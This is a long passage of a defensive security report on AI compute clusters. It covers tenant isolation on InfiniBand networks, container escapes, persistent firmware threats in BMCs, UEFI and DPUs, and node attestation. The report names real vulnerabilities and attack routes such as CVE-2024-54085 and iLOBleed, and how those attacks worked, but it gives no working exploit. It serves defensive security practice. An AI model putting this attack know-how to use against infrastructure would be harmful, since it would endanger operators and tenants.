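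The database held live GPU use, the amount of data in each directory, project names, the names of running containers and the number of requests AI models were serving. It also held measurements from firewalls and switches. Some tenants were resellers, and the database exposed their customers too. A competitor could use this data to learn when a company was training and how busy its service was, and an attacker could use it to pick out the machines worth attacking, though none of this amounts to stealing a model.

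The provider had assumed that tenants would use the database only through the dashboard. The fix is to give each tenant a key that works only for its own data, so that a mistake in the dashboard's display doesn't expose other tenants' data. vCluster's checklist for operators recommends testing this. The fault is easy to miss because the dashboard looked right after the first correction.

### Partition keys and 532 visible endpoints

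In an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager finds every device and configures the switches and network cards. Two kinds of key provide most of the separation between tenants.

Each data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. According to NVIDIA's security guide, the hardware accepts a packet only if the partition numbers match and at least one of the two devices is a full member. Two limited members can't communicate with each other. Nodes can't choose their own partitions, because the subnet manager writes the permitted keys into the network cards, and also into the switches if the operator turns on checking there.

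The subnet manager also gives each device a management key, and the device rejects any change to its settings that arrives without that key. If an operator sets no management keys, a tenant with root access might be able to pose as the subnet manager and rewrite the partitions.

NVIDIA's guide compares these keys to access tokens and states that they have no role in cryptographic operations. Partitions keep one tenant's traffic away from another's but don't encrypt it, so the guide is more accurate than an NVIDIA product announcement that describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated".

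The default partition has to include every device, since the subnet manager must be able to reach them all. Tenants should be limited members of it, which lets them communicate only with the subnet manager. One provider in SemiAnalysis's tests had created a private partition for the testers but left the default partition active, with a full-member key. It had also not set up the key that protects sensitive requests to the network's directory. A routine query returned 532 machine names and other endpoints, and the names revealed other customers and internal partitions.

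The testers stopped there and told the provider to fix both keys, so they didn't find out whether they could exchange data with those machines. The membership rules, though, let a full member communicate with everyone in its partition.

This case appears to come from tests that SemiAnalysis finished in November 2025, before the 2026 round. The provider said its engineers had corrected the keys by the end of that year. In April 2026 its marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the sentence about the visible endpoints, because it might damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected a date. The unfinished cluster had a similar fault in 2026, so at least two providers have made this mistake.

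NVIDIA admits that its isolation features "remain underutilized" and blames this on InfiniBand being less widely understood than Ethernet. To address this, it offers ready-made security profiles, which it says cut set-up time from hours or days to minutes. The choice of profile matters because the ordinary cloud profile turns on partition keys, but NVIDIA lists full protection of the management keys only under the stricter one.

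Oracle built much tighter controls for clusters whose tenants have root access. It notes that InfiniBand's designers had trusted organisations in mind, not hostile tenants. In Oracle's clusters, tenants are limited members of the default partition, and both the network card and the switch check partition keys. Every device has its own management key, which changes daily.

Oracle's engineers also discovered that a tenant with root access could change the hardware identifier on a network card. This undermined the partitioning scheme, because the subnet manager uses that identifier to assign the card to a partition. Oracle now records the identifiers in the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete plan of the network. If the wrong identifier appears at a port, the subnet manager disables that port and leaves the identifier's real owner connected.

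A plan of this kind also controls capacity additions, because a new node can't use the network until someone has entered it. But the plan must change with every delivery and repair. NVIDIA warns that the network won't work properly otherwise, and Oracle has automated the updates. Oracle is describing its own product and offers no outside test, but it explains which attack each measure is meant to stop.

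Settings that were correct at first can also change later. The software described in NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* compares the actual partition members with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. It raises an alert if a tenant's node is a full member of the default partition, so it would probably have caught the fault behind the 532 endpoints. It also does not give a machine to its next tenant until the old memberships are gone.

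### Why a second barrier matters

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs, and many AI cloud services depend on it. In May 2025, researchers from the security company Wiz reported a flaw in it (CVE-2025-23266) at a hacking contest in Berlin. NVIDIA published a fix in July. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10.

When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full rights on the server. The helper used to accept some settings from the container itself, on the assumption that they were harmless. A tenant who prepared the container could use those settings to take control of the helper, and through it the server. The toolkit stopped passing such settings to the helper in version 1.17.8.

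Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* stresses that the server doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the container. A firewall at the edge of the cluster therefore doesn't stop it. The danger is greatest in cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. The day after the flaw was published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks but rated the technical impact "total", according to GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws.

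About a year later, Nanos and colleagues used this flaw to escape from containers at several providers. Each container there ran inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of only the virtual machine, and they didn't try to break out of it. On a cluster that separates tenants with containers alone, the same flaw would have given them control of the physical server and access to every tenant on it.

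A second barrier adds less protection when the same clusters tend to have weaknesses in both. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tenant could get through the containers on one cluster in ten and through the virtual machines on one in a hundred. If the two weaknesses are independent, both are present on one cluster in a thousand. But a provider that forgets to patch one thing tends to forget others. In a comparison that Nanos and colleagues published, one unnamed provider failed all four version checks, which covered software from three different layers and the firmware of a network card. In the extreme case, where every cluster with weak virtual machines also has weak containers, a tenant could get through both on one cluster in a hundred.

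Patching would have fixed this flaw, but Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before, and every flaw exists for some time before anyone fixes it. Wiz advises assuming that containers will fail and putting at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, behind them. Wiz sells cloud security and so has an interest in giving this advice, but SemiAnalysis's tests support it.

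### The Bristol design

Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has to serve medical researchers with confidential data as well as teams that want to run AI models in a sealed environment. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on a group of its nodes. The team, from the university and the manufacturer HPE, wanted tenants to share the fast backend network without being able to reach each other.

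The usual Kubernetes network rules, even if written perfectly, can't secure the cluster's fastest network. They apply only to traffic that passes through the operating system, and that network uses RDMA, which bypasses it.

Watson and colleagues adapted an earlier method that uses the network hardware to keep jobs' traffic separate. Each job gets a virtual network identifier, a number much like a partition key. When one of the job's containers starts, software outside the container ties this number to the container's network namespace, the part of the operating system that determines which network devices are visible to the container. Programs inside the container can't change this link. When a program opens an RDMA connection, the system checks that the connection comes from the right namespace, and the network card then marks every packet with the job's number. The switch forwards packets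 only to members of the same group, and the receiving card checks the number again.

Watson and colleagues tested this in four steps. Two containers with the same number could communicate on one node, and then across two nodes. When the researchers changed the number on one side, the connection stopped. They then gave a third container the number and service identifier of one of the others and had it try to listen in, but it couldn't open a connection because it was in the wrong namespace. This last test is a good one because it assumes that the attacker already knows the secret values. The researchers call it preliminary, and it was their only attempt to break in.

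The isolation barely slowed communication. Small messages between containers took about 3.11 microseconds under Kubernetes, whether or not the isolation was on. Without Kubernetes they took 2.22 microseconds, so Kubernetes added 40% to the latency. For large messages, all the set-ups reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second.

In Watson and colleagues' design, jobs that use the fast network have to run with special privileges because they need files from the host system. The team admits that this gives an attacker a broad target and works against the purpose of the isolation. The drawback is serious because the design relies on containers to separate tenants, and a privileged container is easier to escape from. The network barrier is strong, but the barrier on each node may be weaker than in an ordinary Kubernetes cluster.

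The set-up also has practical problems. The network card gives users only three of a certain hardware resource, and each isolated container takes one, so few containers fit on a node. Identifiers can run out if nobody deletes finished jobs. The set-up combines several modified components, including one that its developers seem to have abandoned. For storage, the team used encrypted volumes on the nodes' own drives, which avoids a shared file system but limits how much data a project can keep.

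The researchers plan to reduce the privileges and simplify the software before offering it as a regular service. Until then, an operator could combine the network design with dedicated nodes or virtual machines. The operator could also run the third and fourth tests, which need only a few containers and would be worth repeating whenever new nodes join the network.

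## What can be wrong with a machine before its operating system starts?

Erasing a node's drives and reinstalling its operating system leaves the firmware on its other components in place, so an operator can't clean the node for its next tenant with those steps alone. Someone could have changed that firmware before the node arrived, during an earlier lease, or over the management network.

### What a reinstallation leaves behind

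The BMC starts as soon as the server has power, before the main processor has run any code. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the BMC as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, storage and copy of Linux. On some models, the BMC can read the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it.

The main processor then runs UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), which prepares the hardware and starts the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson explain that malicious UEFI code can be on a drive or in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. Erasing the drive removes any malicious code stored there, but not code in the chip.

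| Cleaning step | What it replaces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the operating system | Software on the server's drives | All firmware |
| Replace the drives | The drives and their own firmware | Firmware on the motherboard, cards and accelerators |
| Update the BMC | BMC firmware, if the update really takes place | UEFI, DPU and all other firmware |
| Reinstall the DPU | The DPU's operating system and, if included, its firmware | Everything outside the DPU |

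The condition in the third row comes from a real attack. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malicious firmware in the management controllers of HPE servers. According to Moore, it had been there since about 2020 and could wipe a server's drives on command. When administrators tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* adds that four years earlier HP had fixed the flaw the attackers used, but the victims hadn't installed the fix. An operator therefore can't treat the version number a BMC reports as proof of what the BMC is running.

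Attackers have also put malicious code into UEFI. In 2018 the security company ESET reported LoJax, which hid in the flash memory on the motherboard. Researchers have since found other ways to attack UEFI. Binarly (2026), a firmware security company, describes a laboratory attack called LogoFAIL, in which a damaged picture file on the drive let researchers run their own code during startup. The firmware's developers had assumed that picture files were harmless. A firmware update that handles these files safely fixes the flaw.

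There is less evidence for accelerators and storage controllers. Guo and Tomlinson list the firmware in these parts among the threats but describe no attack that used it. It still makes sense to include them in any cleaning procedure, since reinstalling Linux can't rule out compromised firmware.

### Tampering before delivery

Many people handle a server before it reaches the cluster, and any of them could change its firmware, swap a part or add a hidden chip. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors. They cite no example involving this hardware, but for the software supply chain they cite a malicious package that attackers slipped into the PyTorch machine-learning framework in December 2022. Every entry in Moore's timeline of attacks on BMCs involves flawed or malicious software, and none involves an added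 chip.

Hardware implants may exist without public evidence, because they would be hard to find and a victim would have reasons to keep quiet. But an operator with a limited budget should probably deal with the better-documented problems first.

One of these problems is old firmware. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* warns that new equipment almost always ships with outdated versions. Eclypsium sells firmware security, but the claim is plausible because a server can spend months in production and storage while its maker publishes fixes. A new node can therefore arrive with publicly known flaws even if nobody has tampered with it.

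A server may also still have its factory password. HPE gives each server a different one and prints it on a label, so anyone who handles or photographs the machine can read it. Moore found 694 HPE servers in use at 84 organisations that still had their factory password. Nearly all had an older generation of controller, iLO 4. About 8.6% of the iLO 4 controllers he could check had kept the password, compared with one in 4,185 for the next generation. Operators can fix this by replacing the password before the server joins any shared network.

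A counterfeit card or second-hand part could exploit a weakness in how a BMC communicates with the components around it. The BMC regularly requests identifying information from these components, which include power supplies and network cards. Moore reports that nothing on this internal connection checks whether a component is genuine, and that some of the code that reads the replies mishandles malformed ones. He gives no example of an attacker using this weakness.

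The main technical defence against altered firmware is a hardware root of trust, but its value depends on how it checks the code. Moore found BMCs that protected their firmware or settings with only a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one. A digital signature is much stronger because only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce it. But one maker's BMC read the key for checking signatures from a file that an attacker could replace.

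Supermicro's BMCs have had similar problems. According to Ars Technica, Binarly re-examined them after Supermicro had patched an earlier flaw, and found two more that would let an attacker install lasting malware. Binarly says the affected machines include servers in AI data centres. These are research findings, and Ars Technica does not present them as actual attacks.

A root of trust also can't reveal an added chip that doesn't change the firmware and only reads the signals passing between other parts. To detect such a chip, the operator needs records of which parts the maker installed, sealed shipments, and someone to open a sample of the machines. These measures belong with the operator's other checks before admission.

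### What a previous tenant can leave behind

The tenant of a bare-metal server administers its operating system, but many BMCs were designed on the assumption that this administrator also owns the server. These BMCs accept commands from the server over an internal channel without requiring a BMC password. OpenBMC, open-source firmware that several makers build on, gives these commands full administrator rights by default. A tenant could use them to create a BMC account that still works after the lease ends.

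Eclypsium's *A Historic First* recalls that the company demonstrated this danger in 2019 under the name Cloudborne. Its researchers showed how a customer of a bare-metal cloud could install malicious BMC firmware that would remain on the server when the provider rented it to someone else. The demonstration was not an attack on a real customer, but it showed that removing the old tenant's data does not ensure that a server is clean.

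Moore says bare-metal providers now disable the internal channel, but he doesn't say how many do so or how he checked. Disabling it can't protect every server, because some BMC chips have other connections to the server. On two widely used older models, built-in hardware bridges let an administrator of the server read and write the BMC's memory directly. Researchers disclosed this flaw, called Pantsdown, in January 2019. Firmware can switch the bridges off, but manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years.

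Some providers also still skip the cleaning. Nanos and colleagues found providers that passed machines on without a fresh installation, and these providers were probably not replacing the firmware either.

The risk builds up over the life of a node. Suppose that one tenant in 1,000 tampers with firmware and that a node has had 20 tenants, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one of them tampered with it is

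1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%.

If the operator never cleans the firmware, the 21st tenant faces this full 2% risk. If the operator reflashes the firmware (overwrites it with a known-good copy) after every lease, and this defeats nine out of ten kinds of tampering, the risk falls to about 0.2%. Repeated reflashing doesn't reduce it much further, because malware that survives the first attempt, as iLOBleed did, will probably survive later ones. These figures are invented, but they show why an operator should use a reflashing method that doesn't rely on the component being cleaned.

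During the lease, the operator should close every path from the server to its BMC that the tenant doesn't need. After the lease, it should reflash the firmware and check the result. It should also clear the accelerators' memory, since Guo and Tomlinson warn that anything left there could reveal one tenant's data to the next.

### DPUs that trust the server

The same mistake can affect the DPU. If the DPU runs the firewall between tenants, it protects them only as long as no tenant can change its software.

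NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs have a mode called "host-trusted", which Nanos and colleagues say is the default. In this mode, an administrator of the server can reach the DPU's processor through a direct internal link and install a new operating system on it.

By default, the DPU trusts whoever has administrator rights on the server. This is convenient for a company that runs only its own work on its own servers. The same staff manage the server and the card, so they gain nothing by locking themselves out, and they can repair a broken card without a separate connection. But when an operator rents out a server, the tenant has administrator rights, so the default setting trusts the person the DPU is there to restrict. A tenant who took over the card might be able to rewrite the firewall rules, and the altered software would remain after the operator reinstalled the server.

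Nanos and colleagues looked for the internal link from inside clusters they had rented. After checking only a handful of providers, they found at least one server where it was open. This shows that the mistake occurs in commercial clouds, but the sample is too small to estimate how common it is. They don't report taking control of a DPU or finding one that an earlier tenant had altered. The open link provides the access needed for contamination through a DPU, so the attack is plausible, but nobody has publicly documented it in a neocloud.

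Operators can mostly fix this through configuration. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the internal link and restricts the server's ability to install firmware on the card. The DPU then looks like an ordinary network card to the tenant. Nanos and colleagues also recommend reinstalling the DPU and its firmware between tenants, which would remove changes someone made before the operator switched modes.

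### CVE-2024-54085 and the management network

An attacker on the management network can compromise a machine without having rented or handled it. The best-documented recent example is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025.

MegaRAC lets administrators manage a server through Redfish, a standard interface for sending commands over a network. It also accepted some commands without a password if they came from the server itself. It determined where a command came from using information in the request, which the sender could fake. An outsider could therefore pose as the server and create an administrator account. As with the DPU setting, the software gave the host special trust, but here an attacker didn't need to control the host.

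The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 for BMCs reachable from the internet. Eclypsium scored it 9.6 for an attacker already on a neighbouring network. With administrator access to the BMC, an attacker could install malware, alter firmware, damage the hardware or restart the server endlessly. Eclypsium also warns that an attacker who controls one BMC could send commands to all the others on the same part of the management network, making those servers restart repeatedly without the operator being able to stop it. Eclypsium reports no case of this happening.

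The flaw spread widely because AMI supplies BMC software to many manufacturers. Eclypsium confirmed it on HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server, and on machines from Asus and ASRock Rack, though for ASRock Rack the researchers only analysed the code. SecurityWeek adds Lenovo to the confirmed makers, and The Stack also lists Gigabyte, NetApp, Siemens and Blackcore. Eclypsium estimates that the flaw affects more than a dozen manufacturers. Many more companies, including Dell and NVIDIA, have used AMI's BMC software in some products, but those products didn't necessarily have the flaw.

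AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, in MegaRAC versions 12.7 and 13.5. Operators generally couldn't install it immediately, because each server maker first had to build it into its own firmware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that HPE and Lenovo had done so early on. On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's release, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, gives federal agencies a deadline of 16 July. According to Eclypsium, this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

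In its listing, CISA confirmed that someone had exploited the flaw but named neither the attackers nor the victims, so outsiders can't tell from it whether an AI cluster was among the targets. The number of vulnerable machines is also unclear. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 possibly vulnerable machines on the public internet in March. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) reports 4,110 devices that seemed to run MegaRAC, but Censys couldn't determine their versions.

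Other attacks on BMCs are stronger evidence of the general threat. Moore's timeline includes JungleSec, ransomware that criminals installed through BMCs in 2018. Chamorro and Weekly write in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that attackers have used management interfaces for ransomware, implants and disruption. Both worked for Cloudflare, which had just learned of critical flaws in the BMC software on its own servers.

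### Why a private network is not enough

The first countermeasure is to keep BMCs off the internet and on a dedicated management network that no tenant can reach. This would have stopped an outsider from using CVE-2024-54085 directly, but it can make operators careless about security inside that network. Moore compared about 125,000 management devices on the public internet with about 130,000 on companies' internal networks. Counting the new flaws he had found, an attacker could take over 22.9% of the public devices and 29.2% of the internal ones without a password. Moore suspects the worst public devices have already disappeared because attackers got to them. His internal sample covers companies in general, so the rate in AI clusters could be quite different.

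The management network may also be less separate than it appears on the operator's diagram. Some motherboards let the BMC share the server's network port instead of using its own. The BMC then sits behind rules written for the server's ordinary traffic. An administrator can switch between the shared and separate ports with a command, so the setting is worth checking on every new or repaired node.

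Operators should also limit the damage a single bad BMC can do. They can block BMCs from contacting one another, require administrators to connect through a closely monitored gateway, and give each BMC a different password. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) adds that someone must be clearly responsible for BMCs, because otherwise the infrastructure and security teams both tend to overlook them.

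Patching will remain necessary because researchers keep finding new flaws. CVE-2024-54085 appeared after AMI had fixed a similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium couldn't tell whether the earlier fix was responsible. Moore's project, which relied heavily on AI models to examine firmware, produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. Most can be exploited only with a valid login. Installing a fix usually means taking the server out of service, which an operator will be reluctant to do during a training run. A new node isn't running anything yet, so the easiest time to update its firmware is before admission.

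## How can a new node be verified before it is trusted?

An operator can't rely on what a node's firmware reports about itself, as the iLOBleed attack showed. Better evidence comes from sources outside the software being checked, such as factory records, a physical inspection, or measurements signed by a separate security chip.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, warns that cloud companies can't rely on purchase contracts alone, because a product needs protection at every stage from design to operation. A contract can require a network card to ship with its maker's original firmware, but it can't prove that the firmware is still there on delivery.

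### Twelve steps from order to scrap

No single standard covers the whole procedure. The steps below combine several published designs, in the order a node would go through them.

1. The server maker sends a signed parts list for each node. One format is the platform certificate, a file that names the node's components and ties them to its security chip. The operator checks the signature and compares the list with its order.
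2. Staff inspect the node on arrival. They check the seals, compare serial numbers with the parts list and open a sample of the machines. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft aimed at defence against the most capable states, recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical parts.
3. Technicians connect the node to a quarantine network. From there it can reach the servers that update and check it, but not storage, tenants or the backend network.
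4. The operator rewrites the firmware from known-good copies, if possible by a route that doesn't depend on the old firmware. It also replaces the factory passwords and closes any unneeded path between the server and its BMC.
5. The node restarts and performs a measured boot, in which each piece of software records a fingerprint of the next one before running it.
6. The node's security chip signs a report of these fingerprints, and a checking server compares them with reference values.
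7. The operator's certificate authority, the system that issues digital identities to machines, gives the node a certificate that expires within hours or days.
8. The operator tests isolation by trying to reach other tenants' machines, their files and the management network from the new node. All of these attempts should fail. Tests of the chips' arithmetic can run at this stage too.
9. Whoever has the authority admits the node. The operator then gives it access to the scheduler, the storage it needs and the backend network.
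10. The operator repeats the checks after every restart, firmware update, repair and change of tenant. A replacement part starts again at step 1.
11. If the node fails a check or turns out to run a flawed version, the operator revokes its certificate and returns it to quarantine.
12. At retirement, the operator revokes the remaining credentials, erases the drives and removes the node's chip from its list of accepted devices.

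Rewriting the firmware in step 4 can destroy evidence of tampering. An operator that does this immediately may clean a compromised delivery without learning that one of its suppliers has a problem. The operator should first copy the original firmware from at least some of the nodes and compare it with the maker's version.

Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. These tests should confirm that the accelerator keeps the host server out of protected memory, produces valid attestation reports and rejects unsigned firmware. How much a sample reveals depends on how many units are bad. Suppose that 1% of a 10,000-node delivery is bad and that the test never misses a bad node. A random sample of 300 nodes would then contain at least one bad node with a probability of about

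1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If only one node in a delivery of 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Sampling works well for finding a production-line problem that affects many nodes, but it will probably miss one machine that somebody tampered with on its way to a particular customer. Attestation covers every node, so it has a better chance of catching that machine if the tampering changed the firmware.

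### Measured boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has registers for recording what a machine loads as it starts. Software can add to these registers but can't set them to a value of its choice, and they return to their starting value only when the machine restarts. Each time a program sends in the measurement of the next one, the TPM calculates

new register = hash(old register || measurement).

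The symbol || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, gives a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the input produces a very different number.

A toy hash shows how this works. It triples the old register value, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. In this example, the register starts at 0, the boot firmware has a measurement of 12, and the bootloader, which loads the operating system, has a measurement of 45.

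- After the boot firmware: 3 × 0 + 12 = 12
- After the bootloader: 3 × 12 + 45 = 81

A clean node's register always ends at 81. If someone alters the boot firmware so that its measurement becomes 13, the register goes to 13 and then to 84. The loading order matters too, since starting with the bootloader would give 45 and then 47. With the toy hash, an attacker could get back to 81 by writing a bootloader with a measurement of 42. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a program.

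The TPM only stores the measurements it receives. Another component has to send them, according to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) guide by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The first code that runs is therefore especially important, because no earlier code has measured it. An attacker who replaced it could send the TPM the measurements of a clean machine.

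Google addresses this problem with its own chip, Titan. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that Titan sits between the flash memory that holds the boot firmware and the processors that load it, including the BMC. In a statement quoted by Data Center Knowledge, Google says it holds the machine in reset while Titan verifies the firmware. Google therefore knows what ran from the first instruction onwards.

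Smaller components, such as network cards, often have no TPM, and some use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) instead. A DICE chip combines a secret from the factory with the measurement of the firmware it is about to run, and the component derives its keys from the result. Altered firmware gets different keys, so it can't sign reports as the original.

### One attestation exchange

Birkholz and colleagues name the roles in an attestation. The node is the attester and the checking server is the verifier. The relying party is the system that acts on the result, such as a server that holds decryption keys. The maker is usually both the endorser, which vouches for the security chip, and the reference value provider, which publishes the known-good measurements.

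Suppose the node from the toy example requests the key to encrypted model weights. The verifier first picks a random number it has never used before, say 7041, and sends it to the node. The node creates a new public and private key pair. Its security chip then signs a report containing the number 7041, the register value 81 and the public key. The node sends the verifier this report and a log of the individual measurements, 12 and 45.

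The verifier checks the signature and confirms that it came from a chip the maker has endorsed. It then checks the random number, because an attacker could otherwise replay a report from before someone altered the node. Next, it runs the logged measurements through the formula. If the result is 81, the log is consistent with the register, and the verifier can compare 12 and 45 with the reference values for the firmware and the bootloader.

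If everything matches, the verifier signs a result and sends it to the key server. The key server applies its own rules, such as which groups of nodes may run the model. If the rules allow it, the server takes the key that decrypts the weights, encrypts it with the node's public key, and sends it to the node. Only the machine with the matching private key can read it.

A maker's endorsement shows that a chip is genuine, but not that it belongs in the cluster. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A cluster operator likewise needs a list of its own chips, which it can compile from the parts lists in step 1. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft set of security controls from NIST, discusses detecting unauthorised components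 but adds no supercomputer-specific guidance on identifying devices.

An AI node also has many components that need to produce reports. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which one lead component collects signed reports from the others and passes them on. Inside a server, the components can use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for requesting another component's identity and signed measurements. A compromised lead component couldn't forge the other components' signatures without their keys, but it could leave out a component's report. The verifier can detect the omission if it has the parts list and knows how many reports to expect.

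The operator also has to decide how often to involve the verifier. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the node keeps the verifier's signed result and shows it to the scheduler, the storage servers and any other system it needs to use. In the background-check model, each of those systems forwards the node's report to the verifier. This gives a more recent answer, but an overloaded verifier could delay the whole cluster. For large fleets, the verifier can also replace individual random numbers with one shared number that changes regularly, so it doesn't have to track thousands of separate challenges.

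### What Apple does

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives an unusually detailed account of how the company verifies servers for the system of the same name, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple, the checks begin at the factory, where it inventories the components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. In the data centre, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. A node that passes gets a certificate for keys rooted in a secret inside its processor. Users' devices send data only to nodes with valid certificates.

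Apple describes the next stage in the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit report. The certificate authority is offline, and the checks before a certificate is issued need a quorum of several people. A single signing session, which Apple calls a ceremony, may cover thousands of nodes. Software runs the same five checks on each node, one of which compares the node's measurements with a public log of approved releases. A node must pass all five to get a certificate.

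The auditor concluded that these controls were effective between May 2025 and April 2026. The audit did not cover physical security at the three colocation companies Apple uses, whose own audit reports Apple reviews once a year. According to the report, such controls may also miss weaknesses that a manufacturer has designed into a component. The audit is good evidence that Apple follows its procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure would catch a skilled hardware attack.

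Apple's design limits the harm from a bad node that passes the checks. Each user's device encrypts its request for only a small group of nodes, and the system that picks the group doesn't know who the user is. An attacker who compromised one node could therefore read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. This works for short, separate requests but wouldn't help much in a training cluster, where thousands of nodes work on the same model.

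In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can secretly remove them. If a compromised component could leak user data, its software attestation has to depend on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the verification. That seems right for the components the rule covers, but Apple doesn't apply the rule to every component. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer, so the announcement describes some protections that were not yet in place.

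### What Google does

Google runs its checks on ordinary production machines every time they start. Google Cloud explains that each machine needs a credential to communicate with the rest of the fleet. Google encrypts the credential so that Titan unlocks it only if the machine has loaded the intended firmware and operating system. A machine that loads anything else can't use its credential, so it gets no work until an automated repair fixes it.

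Under this system, other machines check a new node's credential instead of reading an attestation report, since a node that can use the credential must have started correctly. This makes the system practical for a large fleet.

The method also helps Google remove vulnerable software. When researchers find a flaw in an operating system kernel, Google releases a fixed version, gives every machine a new credential that works only with that version, and revokes the old credentials. Machines that missed the update then drop out of the cluster without anyone having to search for them.

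Titan's own firmware could also have a flaw. Titan's hardware therefore gives each firmware version access to the keys for that version and all earlier ones, but not later ones. If Google ties a new credential to version 8, a chip running version 7 can't unlock it, so an attacker can't unlock it by reinstalling the older version.

Google acknowledges that someone with physical access could put a device on the connection between the processor and Titan and try to capture the unlocked credential. It plans to address this using TPM standards and Caliptra, a root of trust that chip makers build into the chip package. Google wrote this account in May 2024 and may have changed the system since.

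*A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, a related Google paper, raises the concern that owners who can't run code of their own choice on a device may not fully control what they bought. A cluster operator should therefore find out before buying whether it can approve firmware itself or has to wait for the maker, since that wait could also delay an urgent fix.

### What Amazon and NVIDIA offer

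Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its servers on its own Nitro hardware. Customers can use Nitro attestation to control who gets a secret by telling AWS's key service to decrypt it only for software with particular measurements. The set-up guide from LayerV, a small software vendor, notes that the service has no matching check for encryption, so someone has to store the secret the first time. LayerV recommends doing this inside attested software or during a controlled set-up period. The measurements cover the customer's software, so the customer still relies on Amazon to check the server underneath.

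NVIDIA sells accelerators to operators that run their own clusters, so it provides verification tools and lets the operators decide on the procedure. One tool is a remote service that checks attestation reports from NVIDIA GPUs. The security company CENSUS used this service and Intel's equivalent to examine a Google Cloud machine with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. An operator with such machines needs both results because neither service covers the whole node.

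When an operator uses this service, NVIDIA vouches for the chip, supplies the reference values and makes the comparison. An attacker with enough access inside NVIDIA could undermine all three. The operator can run the comparison on its own servers instead, but it still needs NVIDIA for the other two.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for recording a server's model and its BIOS, BMC and GPU firmware versions, along with who supplies the evidence for each. It is a useful starting point for a list of expected versions, but it takes the GPU firmware version from a command run on the node itself, so the operator should confirm that version through attestation.

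Apple and Google can do more than most operators because they design much of their own hardware and software. A neocloud that buys standard servers can still keep a list of its chips, quarantine new nodes and issue short-lived certificates. Copying Apple's factory inspections would be much harder, since a neocloud usually has no staff at the factory and buys too few machines to dictate terms to the manufacturer.

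### The cost of wrong rejections

Strict checks sometimes reject good nodes, for example because a cable is loose or a reference value is missing. Suppose that an operator receives 10,000 nodes with four accelerators each and that the checks wrongly reject 1% of them. If staff need 24 hours to clear each rejected node, the cost is

10,000 × 0.01 × 4 × 24 = 9,600 accelerator-hours.

The table compares this with two other delays. It assumes that the routine checks take six hours per node.

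| Cause of delay | Idle accelerators | Hours each | Accelerator-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on every node | 40,000 | 6 | 240,000 |
| Wrong rejections at a rate of 1% | 400 | 24 | 9,600 |
| Missing reference value that blocks the whole delivery | 40,000 | 24 | 960,000 |

Wrong rejections are the smallest of the three losses. Shortening the routine checks by 15 minutes would save 10,000 accelerator-hours, slightly more than eliminating every wrong rejection would. The operator could save more by running the security checks during the stress tests that new hardware needs anyway. The worst case is a missing reference value, so it makes sense to test the list of reference values on a few nodes before the rest arrive.

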